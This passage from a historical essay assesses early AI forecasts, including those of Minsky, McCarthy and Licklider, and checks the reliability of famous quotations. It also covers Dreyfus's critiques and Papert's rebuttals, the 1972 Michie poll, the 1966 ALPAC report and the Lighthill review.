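In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said he was "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" of work on machines that solve intellectual problems. He continued, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Muehlhauser reprints the passage, and nobody seems to dispute the quotation.

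Minsky's statement is bold because it is about machines surpassing people, not just matching them, but it is almost impossible to prove wrong. He died in January 2016, aged 88, before any machine had surpassed people in general intelligence. However, he had said only that this may happen, and he gave no probability that could be used to score the prediction. If "our" included his younger listeners, the deadline may not even have passed, since someone who was 20 in 1961 would be 85 in 2026.

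Minsky's thinking is clearer in the 1961 panel discussion where Shannon described Ed Moore's chart. He said he doubted, but still thought it possible, that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory. He was more willing to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. Rosenblatt ran his simulations on the same model of computer. According to a figure Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 Samsung phone could do arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than the 704, yet nobody in 2015 could make that phone as intelligent as a person. Like Turing, Minsky thought the main thing missing was good programs, so he had little reason to expect to wait many decades for faster machines.

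By 1967 Minsky was making predictions without the word "may". On the second page of a book published that year, he listed what machines could already do: play games, learn to play them, handle abstract mathematics and deal with expressions in ordinary language. He called these "the beginnings". He wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

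People usually quote the beginning and end of this sentence without the middle, as Mitchell does. If anything, the cut makes Minsky sound less extreme than he was, because it removes "I am convinced", his only statement of confidence, and the phrase about compartments of intellect, the part somebody could check. "Substantially solved" could mean almost anything by itself, but in the full sentence Minsky is predicting that machines will do nearly every kind of intellectual work, which is close to human-level AI.

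A generation is 25 or 30 years, so the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By the end of that period a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no program could hold a sensible conversation on an open topic or reliably describe an ordinary photograph. Those are large compartments of intellect, so the prediction was plainly false. If "convinced" meant 90% confidence, its Brier penalty is 0.81. The prediction is much closer to true in 2026, after about twice the time he allowed, because machines can now converse, write programs and prove theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove.

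### The *Life* article

The most extreme forecast credited to Minsky is also the least reliable. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in *Life* in November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" would take three to eight years to build. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

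Darrach wrote that he checked this with other AI researchers, whom he did not name in that passage. Many thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common remark, but all agreed that such a machine would come. He added that many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, dismissed talk of independent machines as "cybernetic hoopla".

Minsky's deadline would have fallen between 1973 and 1978, and his colleagues' in 1985. No such machine existed by either date, so the forecasts were wrong, but it is harder to establish whether anyone made them.

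Muehlhauser quotes two histories of AI, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, which both report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal disowning the quotations when the article appeared. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made the forecast up. Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal, so it isn't clear exactly which words Minsky disowned or what he said he had told Darrach instead.

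Bert Raphael's account is more damaging because it concerns something Darrach claimed to have watched. In the article's opening scene, the robot Shakey rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks into rooms until it finds a platform with a block on it, pushes a ramp into place, drives up and knocks the block off. Raphael, who helped lead the Shakey project and spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that the team had been changing computers throughout the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". He also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

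Other mistakes are easy to confirm. Darrach called the robot "Shaky" throughout, though Muehlhauser knows of no Stanford document that spells it that way, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". These errors show carelessness, but a careless reporter can still quote someone accurately. His exaggerations are a better reason to doubt him. He wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions and decide to lay plank bridges over crevices. Crevier wrote that the real robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors". Darrach also expected MIT's chess program, which played like an ordinary club member, to "master the masters" in four or five years.

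The forecast also fits badly with other evidence about Minsky. Three years earlier he had allowed a generation, so he would have had to cut his estimate by more than two thirds for no obvious reason. Darrach himself reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him that it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, "she didn't have it for lunch". People working on that problem would have to be very optimistic to expect a machine that read Shakespeare by 1978.

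None of this proves that Minsky said nothing like it. He and Raphael both had reasons to disown an embarrassing article, especially one that criticized the Pentagon officials who paid for much of their work. Minsky's later memory of his views is not a reliable guide either. In the 1997 interview he said that he had believed in "realism" at the time, and summed it up with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. But in 1967 he had written that he was convinced it would take only a generation. The earliest endorsement of the four-to-four-hundred range that Muehlhauser could find from Minsky was in 1981.

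The 1967 sentence is the right one to use as Minsky's forecast because he wrote it himself, and it was a bad enough forecast on its own. Writers still prefer the more dramatic quotation from the magazine, and The Conversation presents it as Minsky's without mentioning that he denied it. Another remark in Darrach's article needs the same caution. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that once computers were in control, "they might decide to keep us as pets" if people were lucky. The remark resembles Shannon's comparison with dogs, but Shannon's words survive in two versions of an interview he gave, while Minsky's depend on Darrach's account.

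### McCarthy's decade and his five centuries

Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started his AI project at Stanford in 1963, he was aiming for full machine intelligence within ten years, which Moravec called a "then-plausible goal". But in 1977, McCarthy told a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years".

The first of these is Moravec's description of McCarthy's aim, made 25 years after the event, and not a quotation. Moravec joined the Stanford laboratory only in the 1970s, so he was presumably repeating what people there had told him. A founder may also aim to achieve something in ten years without thinking it likely. If McCarthy did expect it, he was wrong, because his laboratory had nothing close to a fully intelligent machine in 1973.

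Some evidence suggests that McCarthy began as an optimist. At the 1961 panel discussion, he told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's general picture of what computers could do was "almost completely false" because it was static. At a conference in 2006, he said the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Muehlhauser guesses from such evidence that McCarthy's early expectations resembled those of Simon and Minsky. That seems likely, but no document from those years contains a prediction with a date in McCarthy's own words.

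McCarthy's 1977 remark is much better documented. He said that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, and that it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. The joke had a serious point. Money and engineers can speed up a project whose principles people already understand, as with the atomic bomb, but they can't be relied on to produce a missing idea, and nobody knows how long one will take.

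A range from 1982 to 2477 is hard to contradict, and how optimistic it is depends on how McCarthy would have spread the probability across it. If he thought every year was equally likely, he was giving only about a 9% chance of success by the end of 2026. If he thought a wait of 5 to 50 years was as likely as one of 50 to 500, the midpoint of his forecast was 2027, so the chance by the end of 2026 was about half. He never said which he meant, and he may not have meant anything so definite.

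The numbers changed as people repeated them. In 1978 a reporter wrote that McCarthy had said household robots were five to 500 years away, which is a different prediction. By 1981 Minsky was quoting him as saying "four to 400 years". Muehlhauser could find no version earlier than 1977. The wide range therefore isn't evidence of how confident the founders were in the 1950s and 1960s, although people sometimes cite it to show that they were never really overconfident. By 1977 the early deadlines had passed, and McCarthy had had plenty of time to learn from them.

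### Which quotations hold up

In this table, a quotation is "sound" if there is good evidence for its wording and for who was responsible for it, whether or not the prediction came true.

| Quotation | Credited to | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perceptron will walk, talk and be conscious (1958) | The Navy | Sound | A reporter's wording of the Navy's expectation; not a quotation from Rosenblatt |
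| Machines will do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years (1960) | Simon | Sound but cut | People omit the next sentence, on which jobs people would keep |
| A science-fiction robot in "10 or 15 years" (1960) | Shannon | Disputed | MIT's transcript doesn't name the speaker |
| Machines "may surpass us" within our lifetime (1961) | Minsky | Sound | People sometimes overlook "may" |
| AI "substantially solved" within a generation (1967) | Minsky | Sound but cut | The missing words state his confidence and define the claim |
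| Average human intelligence in three to eight years (1970) | Minsky | Disputed | He denied it, and the reporter was unreliable |
| "Five to 500 years" (1977) | McCarthy | Sound | No evidence that he said it earlier |
| Robots, dogs and "rooting for the machines" (1987) | Shannon | Sound but cut | Joins two separate answers in reverse order |

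## Who argued against the optimists at the time, and how good were their reasons?

Some early critics thought intelligent machines were impossible, while others only doubted they would arrive soon. John Pierce of Bell Labs, one of the doubters, argued the point with McCarthy and Minsky in 1961, at the MIT panel discussion where Shannon described Ed Moore's chart.

### John Pierce and Minsky's two bets

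Pierce opened his lecture by admitting he was no expert on computers. Muehlhauser recounts that McCarthy agreed with Pierce about what people then used computers for, but called his general picture static because it assumed the computers of 1961 and some already obsolete practices. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy point by point.

Minsky then offered to bet that, with the right program, the IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and that eventually it could read handwriting faster too. "These are nice bets," said Pierce, but he wanted to know how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. He thought people enjoyed talking about the future because nobody can prove that something will not happen. He finished by quoting a slip the head of NASA had made on television about a step-by-step programme in which "each step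 is based on the next".

Pierce was right to ask when, because a prediction with no date can't be proved wrong. McCarthy was also right that the situation would change, but that didn't answer Pierce's question.

Minsky won the bet on print fairly soon, at least in spirit. His colleague Seymour Papert wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that people could buy several dozen kinds of print reader by January 1968. These were not 704s, so they don't quite settle whether a 704 could have read as fast as a person. The 704 carried out about 40,000 instructions a second, and someone who reads 300 words a minute takes in about 30 characters a second. To keep up, the 704 would have had to recognize each character in about 1,300 instructions, which was probably possible for clean type in a single familiar typeface.

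Handwriting took much longer. In the late 1990s, a system built around a neural net called LeNet-5 was reading millions of bank cheques a day. The net has about 340,000 connections, and each needs at least a multiplication and an addition, so a 704 would have needed at least 17 seconds to read a single digit. Minsky was right that computers would read handwriting quickly, but probably wrong that the 704 could. Pierce, who died in 2002 at 92, lived to see machines read print and at least some handwriting.

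Muehlhauser tried to imagine which side he would have taken at the time. He guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. He thinks that after more than 40 hours, he would have been closer to Shannon and Pierce's views.

### Mortimer Taube and Gödel's theorem

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published a book in 1961 arguing that thinking machines were a myth. Muehlhauser found it so unpersuasive that he stopped reading after four chapters.

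Taube's main argument relied on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic has true statements about numbers that it cannot prove. A computer that proves theorems by fixed rules has the same limitation, and Taube concluded that a machine could not be intelligent.

But this counts against machines only if people are free of the limitation, and Turing had already pointed out in 1950 that nobody had proved they were. Muehlhauser replies similarly: if a brain can be intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, why can't a machine? A defender of Taube might answer that a mathematician can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. However, she can see this only if she knows that the axioms are consistent, and a machine that assumes they are can draw the same conclusion. Nor does anybody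 have to prove every truth to be intelligent. The proof checker Lean has exactly the limitation Gödel described, yet in November 2026 Alpöge and Claude used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Taube also argued that computers could not translate. Because the words of one language don't correspond one to one with the words of another, he thought a translator needs intuition, which a computer cannot have. He was right that the words don't correspond. English has one verb, "know", where French has both *savoir* and *connaître*, so a translator has to choose. But he gave little reason to think that a computer could never learn to choose, apart from another appeal to Gödel's theorem, which has nothing to do with translation. He also seemed to argue that machines could not learn, while admitting that some programs already learned to play games such as checkers.

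### A philosopher at RAND

Paul Armer, who ran the computing department at RAND, wanted people to be more tolerant of research on intelligent machines. He reviewed the usual objections in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, which the anthology *Computers and Thought* reprinted in 1963. One of his answers was that people should treat intelligence as a continuum that includes both machines and people, rather than ask whether machines can think, yes or no.

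The idea that intelligence is a continuum is a good answer to someone like Howard Aiken, who said that computers could think no more than a stone. A checkers program that beats its author is plainly further along than a stone. But even if the idea is right, researchers may not be able to get from a checkers program to a person by improving the same kind of program, because methods that work at one end of the continuum may fail further along.

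Armer soon hired Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT and thought they would fail. Brey (2001) writes that RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon. According to an encyclopedia article, *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer believed he was getting an impartial critic. Dreyfus's scathing paper surprised him, and he delayed it for a while, but he decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason not to publish it.

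Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that AI had stalled because people think in ways that programs do not, and that digital computers could never make up the difference. He expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972 and published a further edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in 1992.

### Had the field stalled?

Dreyfus looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In most of them he found early success on the easy part of the problem, and then unexpected difficulty.

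Translation was his best example. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation and mostly learned how complicated language is. By 1963 Oettinger himself called the outlook "grim" for anyone who still hoped for good, fully automatic translation.

The Logic Theorist, a problem-solving program, used rules of thumb to prove 38 of 52 theorems. Dreyfus pointed out that this was weak evidence for the value of such rules, because a program by the logician Hao Wang had proved all 52 in under five minutes without them.

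He also collected predictions whose dates had already passed. They are valuable because they named a task and a near date, so he could check them while people still remembered them.

| Prediction | Source | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device that reads a whole page at a glance | Edwin Reifler | 1957 | 1959 |
| A reliable and versatile print reader | Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, giving the best estimates he knew | 1959 | 1964 |
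| Machines that prove interesting theorems in number theory | Herbert Gelernter | 1960 | 1963 |

Dreyfus found that all three had failed. Bar-Hillel, one of the sharpest critics of machine translation, had quoted Reifler's forecast as an example of over-optimism, but the more cautious estimate he relayed was also too short.

Dreyfus thought AI researchers could still claim to be making progress only because they defined the word very generously. By their definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon.

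Papert replied in January 1968 with a long and angry memo. He wrote that his "maiden Aunt Agatha" held the same conclusions as firmly as Dreyfus did, so he would discuss only the arguments. Dreyfus had taken nearly all his examples from the earliest experiments, many of which came from one anthology. Some of those programs had run only a few times and were probably full of bugs. Papert also thought a maturing field could look stagnant from outside. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, but the specialists designing supersonic airliners in the 1960s worked on separate technical problems, and most could not have built an aeroplane alone.

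Papert answered Dreyfus particularly well on machines that read print. Dreyfus had contrasted their slow progress with the moon project's rapid progress. Papert replied that the difficulty was making a machine that cost less per word than a typist, and that the moon project had about ten thousand times the research budget.

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT, which beat him soundly. The newsletter SIGART printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

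He had a point, since Greenblatt's program came later. But he had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that AI might be near a boundary, and two years later Greenblatt's program had passed it. The program used the same basic approach as its predecessors, searching through moves with the help of rules of thumb, but did so more effectively.

Dreyfus also accused Simon of hiding failures. He said that Newell, Shaw and Simon "kept silent" while their program lost to weak players, and that Simon then published an article in 1962 that made the chess prediction look almost fulfilled. According to Papert, the article was about rules that people could follow by hand to find winning combinations. Four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon described the existing chess programs as mediocre, and Dreyfus quoted that description. The accusation of concealment therefore seems unfair, although Simon's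 predictions had been too bold. Newell and Simon also criticized Dreyfus's paper vigorously, according to Brey.

But Papert could not cite any success in machine translation, which was Dreyfus's best example. He conceded that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that dealt with speech, vision or language, and added that everyone knew this without Dreyfus. Dreyfus was wrong to think that progress in computer chess had stalled, but he was right about translation, which took about another half-century to become first-rate.

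### Three things that people do

Dreyfus attributed the difficulties to machines' lack of three abilities he considered uniquely human. His first examples come from think-aloud transcripts in Newell and Simon's own research.

In one transcript, a chess player says he notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, then works through what he could do about it. Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed. A player has about 30 legal moves in an average position, so there are some 729 million ways to play the next six moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves thought that a player considers fewer than a hundred positions. Dreyfus concluded that the whole board had affected the player from the fringe of his attention, as a ticking clock does when we notice it only because it stops, and that he had not checked the pieces one by one, even unconsciously. Dreyfus called this "zeroing in", and thought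 that programs could do only the next step, "counting out" the possibilities.

This was a perceptive description of what chess programs lacked. Google's AlphaZero now plays in roughly these two stages. A neural net takes in the whole board and picks out promising moves, and a search then counts out what might follow. But AlphaZero runs on digital chips, so zeroing in is not uniquely human. It also wasn't necessary for beating the world champion, because Deep Blue did that mainly by counting out on an enormous scale.

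Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned solutions to logic puzzles by ignoring minor details. The puzzles had twelve rules. Some made large changes, such as reducing "P or P" to "P", while others made small ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The programmers sorted the rules into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program started. Dreyfus objected that this sorting was the part that took insight, and that people had done it. He added that nobody had even suggested how a machine could learn to do it.

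The objection to that program was fair, and pattern recognition had the same problem. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, whom Dreyfus quoted, admitted that "no current program can generate test features of its own". Neural nets now do this routinely. A net trained on labelled photographs learns which features distinguish a cat from a dog, though they aren't always the features that people would call essential. In 2013, researchers found that they could make a net misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice.

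**Tolerance of ambiguity.** Dreyfus illustrated this with an example from Bar-Hillel. Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out, because it would need an encyclopedia of ordinary facts, which he thought were in a sense infinite in number. Dreyfus added that even if someone could store them all, neither a person nor a machine could search the whole list every time a word had two meanings.

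Language models in 2026 handle sentences like this easily. Training has adjusted billions of numbers in each model so that the surrounding words change how it processes "pen". The model doesn't search a list of facts about boxes and pens. This approach is closer to Dreyfus's picture of background knowledge than to the programs he criticized, though it doesn't follow that the model is aware of anything.

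Dreyfus came close to predicting this. He wrote that the only way to make a computer understand and translate a language was to program it to learn about the world, and he quoted Bar-Hillel making the same point. But he dismissed the idea because he thought that learning a language already required the human abilities, so a machine could not acquire them by learning. This was probably his most important mistake, because learning is how machines came to do all three things as well as they do.

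### Programs or computers?

Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes how people have recently rediscovered Dreyfus and how some regard him as vindicated. Whether they are right depends on whether he was talking about the programs of the 1960s or about digital computers in general.

Muehlhauser had expected to find Dreyfus's paper weak, but decided that its criticisms of 1960s AI were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer", which Muehlhauser took as loose wording for a computer running symbolic AI. On that reading, Dreyfus's claims hold up very well, because researchers never did write enough explicit rules to produce general skill in language or vision.

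But that reading is too generous to the last part of the paper, where Dreyfus tried to show that digital computers faced a real limit, "near or far off". He was even clearer in a 1967 article, which Papert quotes. He accepted that some kind of computer could be intelligent, since the brain was an information-processing device and was intelligent, but he argued that a digital computer could not be. Today's neural nets run on digital computers, so this claim was wrong.

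Dreyfus accepted the objection that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle solve the equations that describe it. But he replied that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He was right about this too. He therefore thought that in practice a computer would have to work with explicit facts, and he gave several reasons why they would never be enough.

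One of Dreyfus's arguments concerned betting on horses. A horse's age and past results are usually what matter, but sometimes the race depends on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list everything that might matter. A machine that tried to check it all would never finish, and one that left things out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that people leave things out too, and sometimes do worse than other people. He said Dreyfus had committed the "superhuman human fallacy" by asking the machine to meet a standard that no person meets.

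Another reason concerned context. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend in turn on that word. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any word, which would trap it in a circle. Papert replied with two equations:

*x* + *y* = 101

*x* − *y* = 99

You can't find *x* or *y* from either equation alone, but adding the equations gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Language models deal with words in a somewhat similar way. They start with a rough set of numbers for each word and repeatedly adjust them based on the other words, so they don't have to settle any word first.

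Papert's best criticism was about size. He complained that Dreyfus's theory of computing had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus had written, for instance, that a checkers program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead. If each position allows only five moves, that makes 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion, which would take a computer three years to examine at a million per second. Dreyfus was just as vague about what larger machines might do. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would succeed where the "puny machines" of the first decade had failed. Much larger computers turned out to be a necessary part of the solution.

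They weren't enough, though, without a different kind of program. Dreyfus's argument left two possibilities, writing down explicit rules or simulating the physics of the brain. Researchers succeeded instead by training large neural nets on examples, as Rosenblatt had been doing on a tiny scale since 1958. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later gave this approach credit in a 1980s essay that described two rival schools. One used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, and the other used statistics and took learning as its model.

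Papert didn't foresee it either. In his memo he described two kinds of extremist, the followers of Dreyfus and the romantics who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were "randomly connected" or "self-organizing". He thought that intelligence came from a large amount of knowledge, so an intelligent machine would have to be a very large system. He was right about the size and the knowledge, but the romantics had a better idea of where the knowledge would come from.

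### Goals and bodies

Dreyfus's arguments about human needs have held up better. He thought people decide what matters in a messy problem based on what they want, and that they often begin with only a vague sense that something is wrong. A program has no such sense, so unless the programmer tells it what matters, it needs another program to decide, and that program needs another, without end.

This was too strong as a claim about what computers can do. Simon's example of a problem beyond the methods of 1957 was a manager drafting a sick-leave policy. A language model can now write a decent draft from one vague sentence, though the manager still has to want a policy. People also chose most of the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, and even the circuit theorem that nobody had requested came from work on a question that people had chosen. It is still unclear whether a machine needs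 wants of its own to choose good problems, or could learn to choose them from examples too.

Dreyfus also suspected that intelligence requires a body. In 1965 he mentioned this only in a footnote and declined to defend it there, but he argued for it at length in his 1972 book. Machines that hold conversations and prove theorems without bodies are strong evidence against the general claim. It might still be true of some abilities, such as physical skills.

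Dreyfus's example of a physical skill was table tennis. A robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block, and he doubted that a computer could ever finish its calculations before the ball arrived. Papert replied that the experimenters had chosen a slow camera because it made their programs easier to change, and that the same robot had already caught a ball. He added that he himself had started the story about a robot playing table tennis, as a joke. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating every beginner it played and losing to every advanced player.

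## What did other researchers and the funders believe, and what did the failures cost?

The founders' famous predictions don't reliably show what their colleagues believed. The earliest good evidence is a 1972 poll, taken fifteen years after Simon's banquet address. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie ran Britain's most important AI laboratory, at the University of Edinburgh.

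### What 67 computer scientists expected

Respondents to the poll estimated how many years it would take for a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" to exist, choosing from 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years.

Michie printed the results only as a graph, and later writers give slightly different figures. Muehlhauser, using a table that other researchers published in 1973, reports that 27% of respondents answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years and 42% answered more than 50. These percentages fit 60 answers, split 16, 19 and 25. Müller and Bostrom took the figures 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 from the graph and labelled them percentages in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Those figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly counts of respondents, and the two versions differ by only two people.

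| Answer in 1972 | Share | Calendar years | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Wrong |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Right that it would take longer than 50 years |

In January 2015, Grace pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. That share fell to 42% when the 50-year deadline passed seven years later. The remaining people had given the answer that was easiest to get right, because it had no upper limit.

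Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so their individual answers can't be given Brier scores. But if a funder in 1972 had treated the shares as probabilities, the forecasts would have been a 27% chance of human-level AI by 1992 and a 58% chance by 2022 (35 of the 60 answers). Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be about 0.07 and 0.34. The first is much better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always scores, and the second is worse.

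About a quarter of these researchers were roughly as optimistic as Minsky, who in 1967 had predicted success within a generation. The poll can't show how many would have agreed with him or Simon in 1960, before the early deadlines passed. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is also unclear who ran the poll or how they chose the 67 people.

Another question concerned the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

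Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting how fast the field would move. He thought complete working models of an intelligent system at the most primitive level were "not very far off", but he gave no date for human-level performance. To explain why machines were still far from that level, he pointed to the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon and back. It had only one of the seven abilities he required of an intelligent system, because its programmers had prepared for every probable situation. He thought walking to the tobacconist and back was a much harder mission, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

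McCarthy was just as unwilling to commit to a date. In May 1972 he told Michie that machines more intelligent than people might be five hundred years away, or only five. His well-known range therefore dates from 1972 or earlier, before the 1977 newspaper interview.

### Licklider's 10 or 500 years

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took a cautious view in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, making other people's measurements comparable and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers do this work while people set the goals, think of hypotheses and judge the results.

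Licklider expected machines alone to dominate thinking in the distant future, but he thought a fairly long partnership with humans would come first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not be able to do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. Licklider said this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, then added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500." The remark resembles McCarthy's, but it refers to the length of the partnership. With the five years of development included, machines would take over between 1975 and 2465.

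The Air Force group's date was much too early on any ordinary reading of "much thinking". Licklider's range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but his proposal didn't depend on it, because the partnership would be worth building even if it lasted only ten years, and it has now lasted about sixty. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis as partners in 2026, although Claude supplied the decisive idea and Licklider had expected the ideas to come from people.

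Two years after the paper, Licklider became the first director of the computing office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which paid for most of the work at Minsky's and McCarthy's laboratories. The historian Thomas Haigh describes the arrangement in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and it held no formal competition for the money and did not require specific products in return. Licklider had said in print that machines might need people's help for another five centuries, so the official who first paid for much of American AI can't have been relying on a ten-year deadline.

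### The translation report of 1966

Machine translation had more demanding customers. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had been paying for it for about a decade, mainly because they wanted to read Russian. In October 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait. Another member, Anthony Oettinger, had made the first mechanical dictionary but had given up hope of good automatic translation.

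The ALPAC committee's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, concluded that there had been no useful machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, "and none is in immediate prospect". A Georgetown University project had attempted it in 1962, after eight years of work, but people had to correct the output, and the corrected translation took slightly longer and cost more than translating by hand.

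The report reprinted four systems' translations of part of a Russian article on space biology. One system printed several meanings when it did not resolve an ambiguous word. Its list of seeds included "onion/bow", because the Russian word *luk* means both, and it printed "countries of the world/peace", because *mir* can mean either. In a test with physics texts, people reading unedited machine output were 21% slower than people reading a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

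The committee also found that the government didn't need machine translation. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less.

The committee printed some sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM, and pointed out that they were more readable than anything the systems of the 1960s had produced. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 system was built for a small set of sentences, while the later systems had to handle unprepared text. He is right that the comparison was unfair to the later systems, but it also shows why people had expected too much, since they had judged the whole problem by a demonstration of the easy part.

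The committee reported that the government had spent about $20 million in ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate for American research on translation, because the total included computer equipment, research abroad and $59,000 for the committee itself. Either figure averages $2 million a year or less. In a statement added to the report, Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more than the agencies had been spending on translation, but he wanted the money to go to basic questions.

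The Academy attached his statement because it feared that the report alone might end support for this research too. Press coverage focused mostly on the criticism. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "plain untransistorized man" had scored a victory over the computer, and *Communications of the ACM* reported that bad publicity had left the future of machine translation uncertain.

The US government stopped most of its funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Hutchins found that projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975, though some histories say that the government cancelled everything. Other projects had ended before the committee reported, including Georgetown's, which received no funding after 1963. The damage to the subject's reputation lasted longer, and Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in machine translation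 was "almost shameful".

The report's forecast held up very well, as first-rate machine translation took about another half-century. The committee never called it impossible, and quoted Victor Yngve, who led the translation work at MIT, as saying he was convinced it would come one day but could not guess when.

### Lighthill's two months

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, who chaired Britain's Science Research Council, asked James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill was an eminent applied mathematician, best known for his work on fluids and jet engine noise. He agreed on the understanding that he would describe how the field looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading (Lighthill 1972, *Lighthill Report*). Expenses found among Lighthill's papers show that he charged £491.40, for 39 days at £12.60 a day (Agar 2020, *What is science for?*).

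Lighthill divided the field into automation for practical purposes (category A), the use of computers to study the brain (category C), and a bridge between them (category B), which included building general-purpose robots. He thought A and C were worthwhile, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes that he praised the tangible gains from factory automation. He was dismissive of B, partly because of the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If each step offers ten choices, a computer ten times faster can look only one step further ahead. He wrote that in theorem proving "hopes have been disappointed" for this reason.

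He made one partial exception for a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that could discuss a simulated world of toy blocks in English. He praised it highly but added, "One swallow does not make a summer."

The Council published his survey with four replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh agreed that AI's main scientific value lay in explaining human thought, but believed Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, wrote the longest reply. Michie complained that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too fast and had consulted too few AI experts, especially abroad, although the acknowledgements included McCarthy, Minsky and Good.

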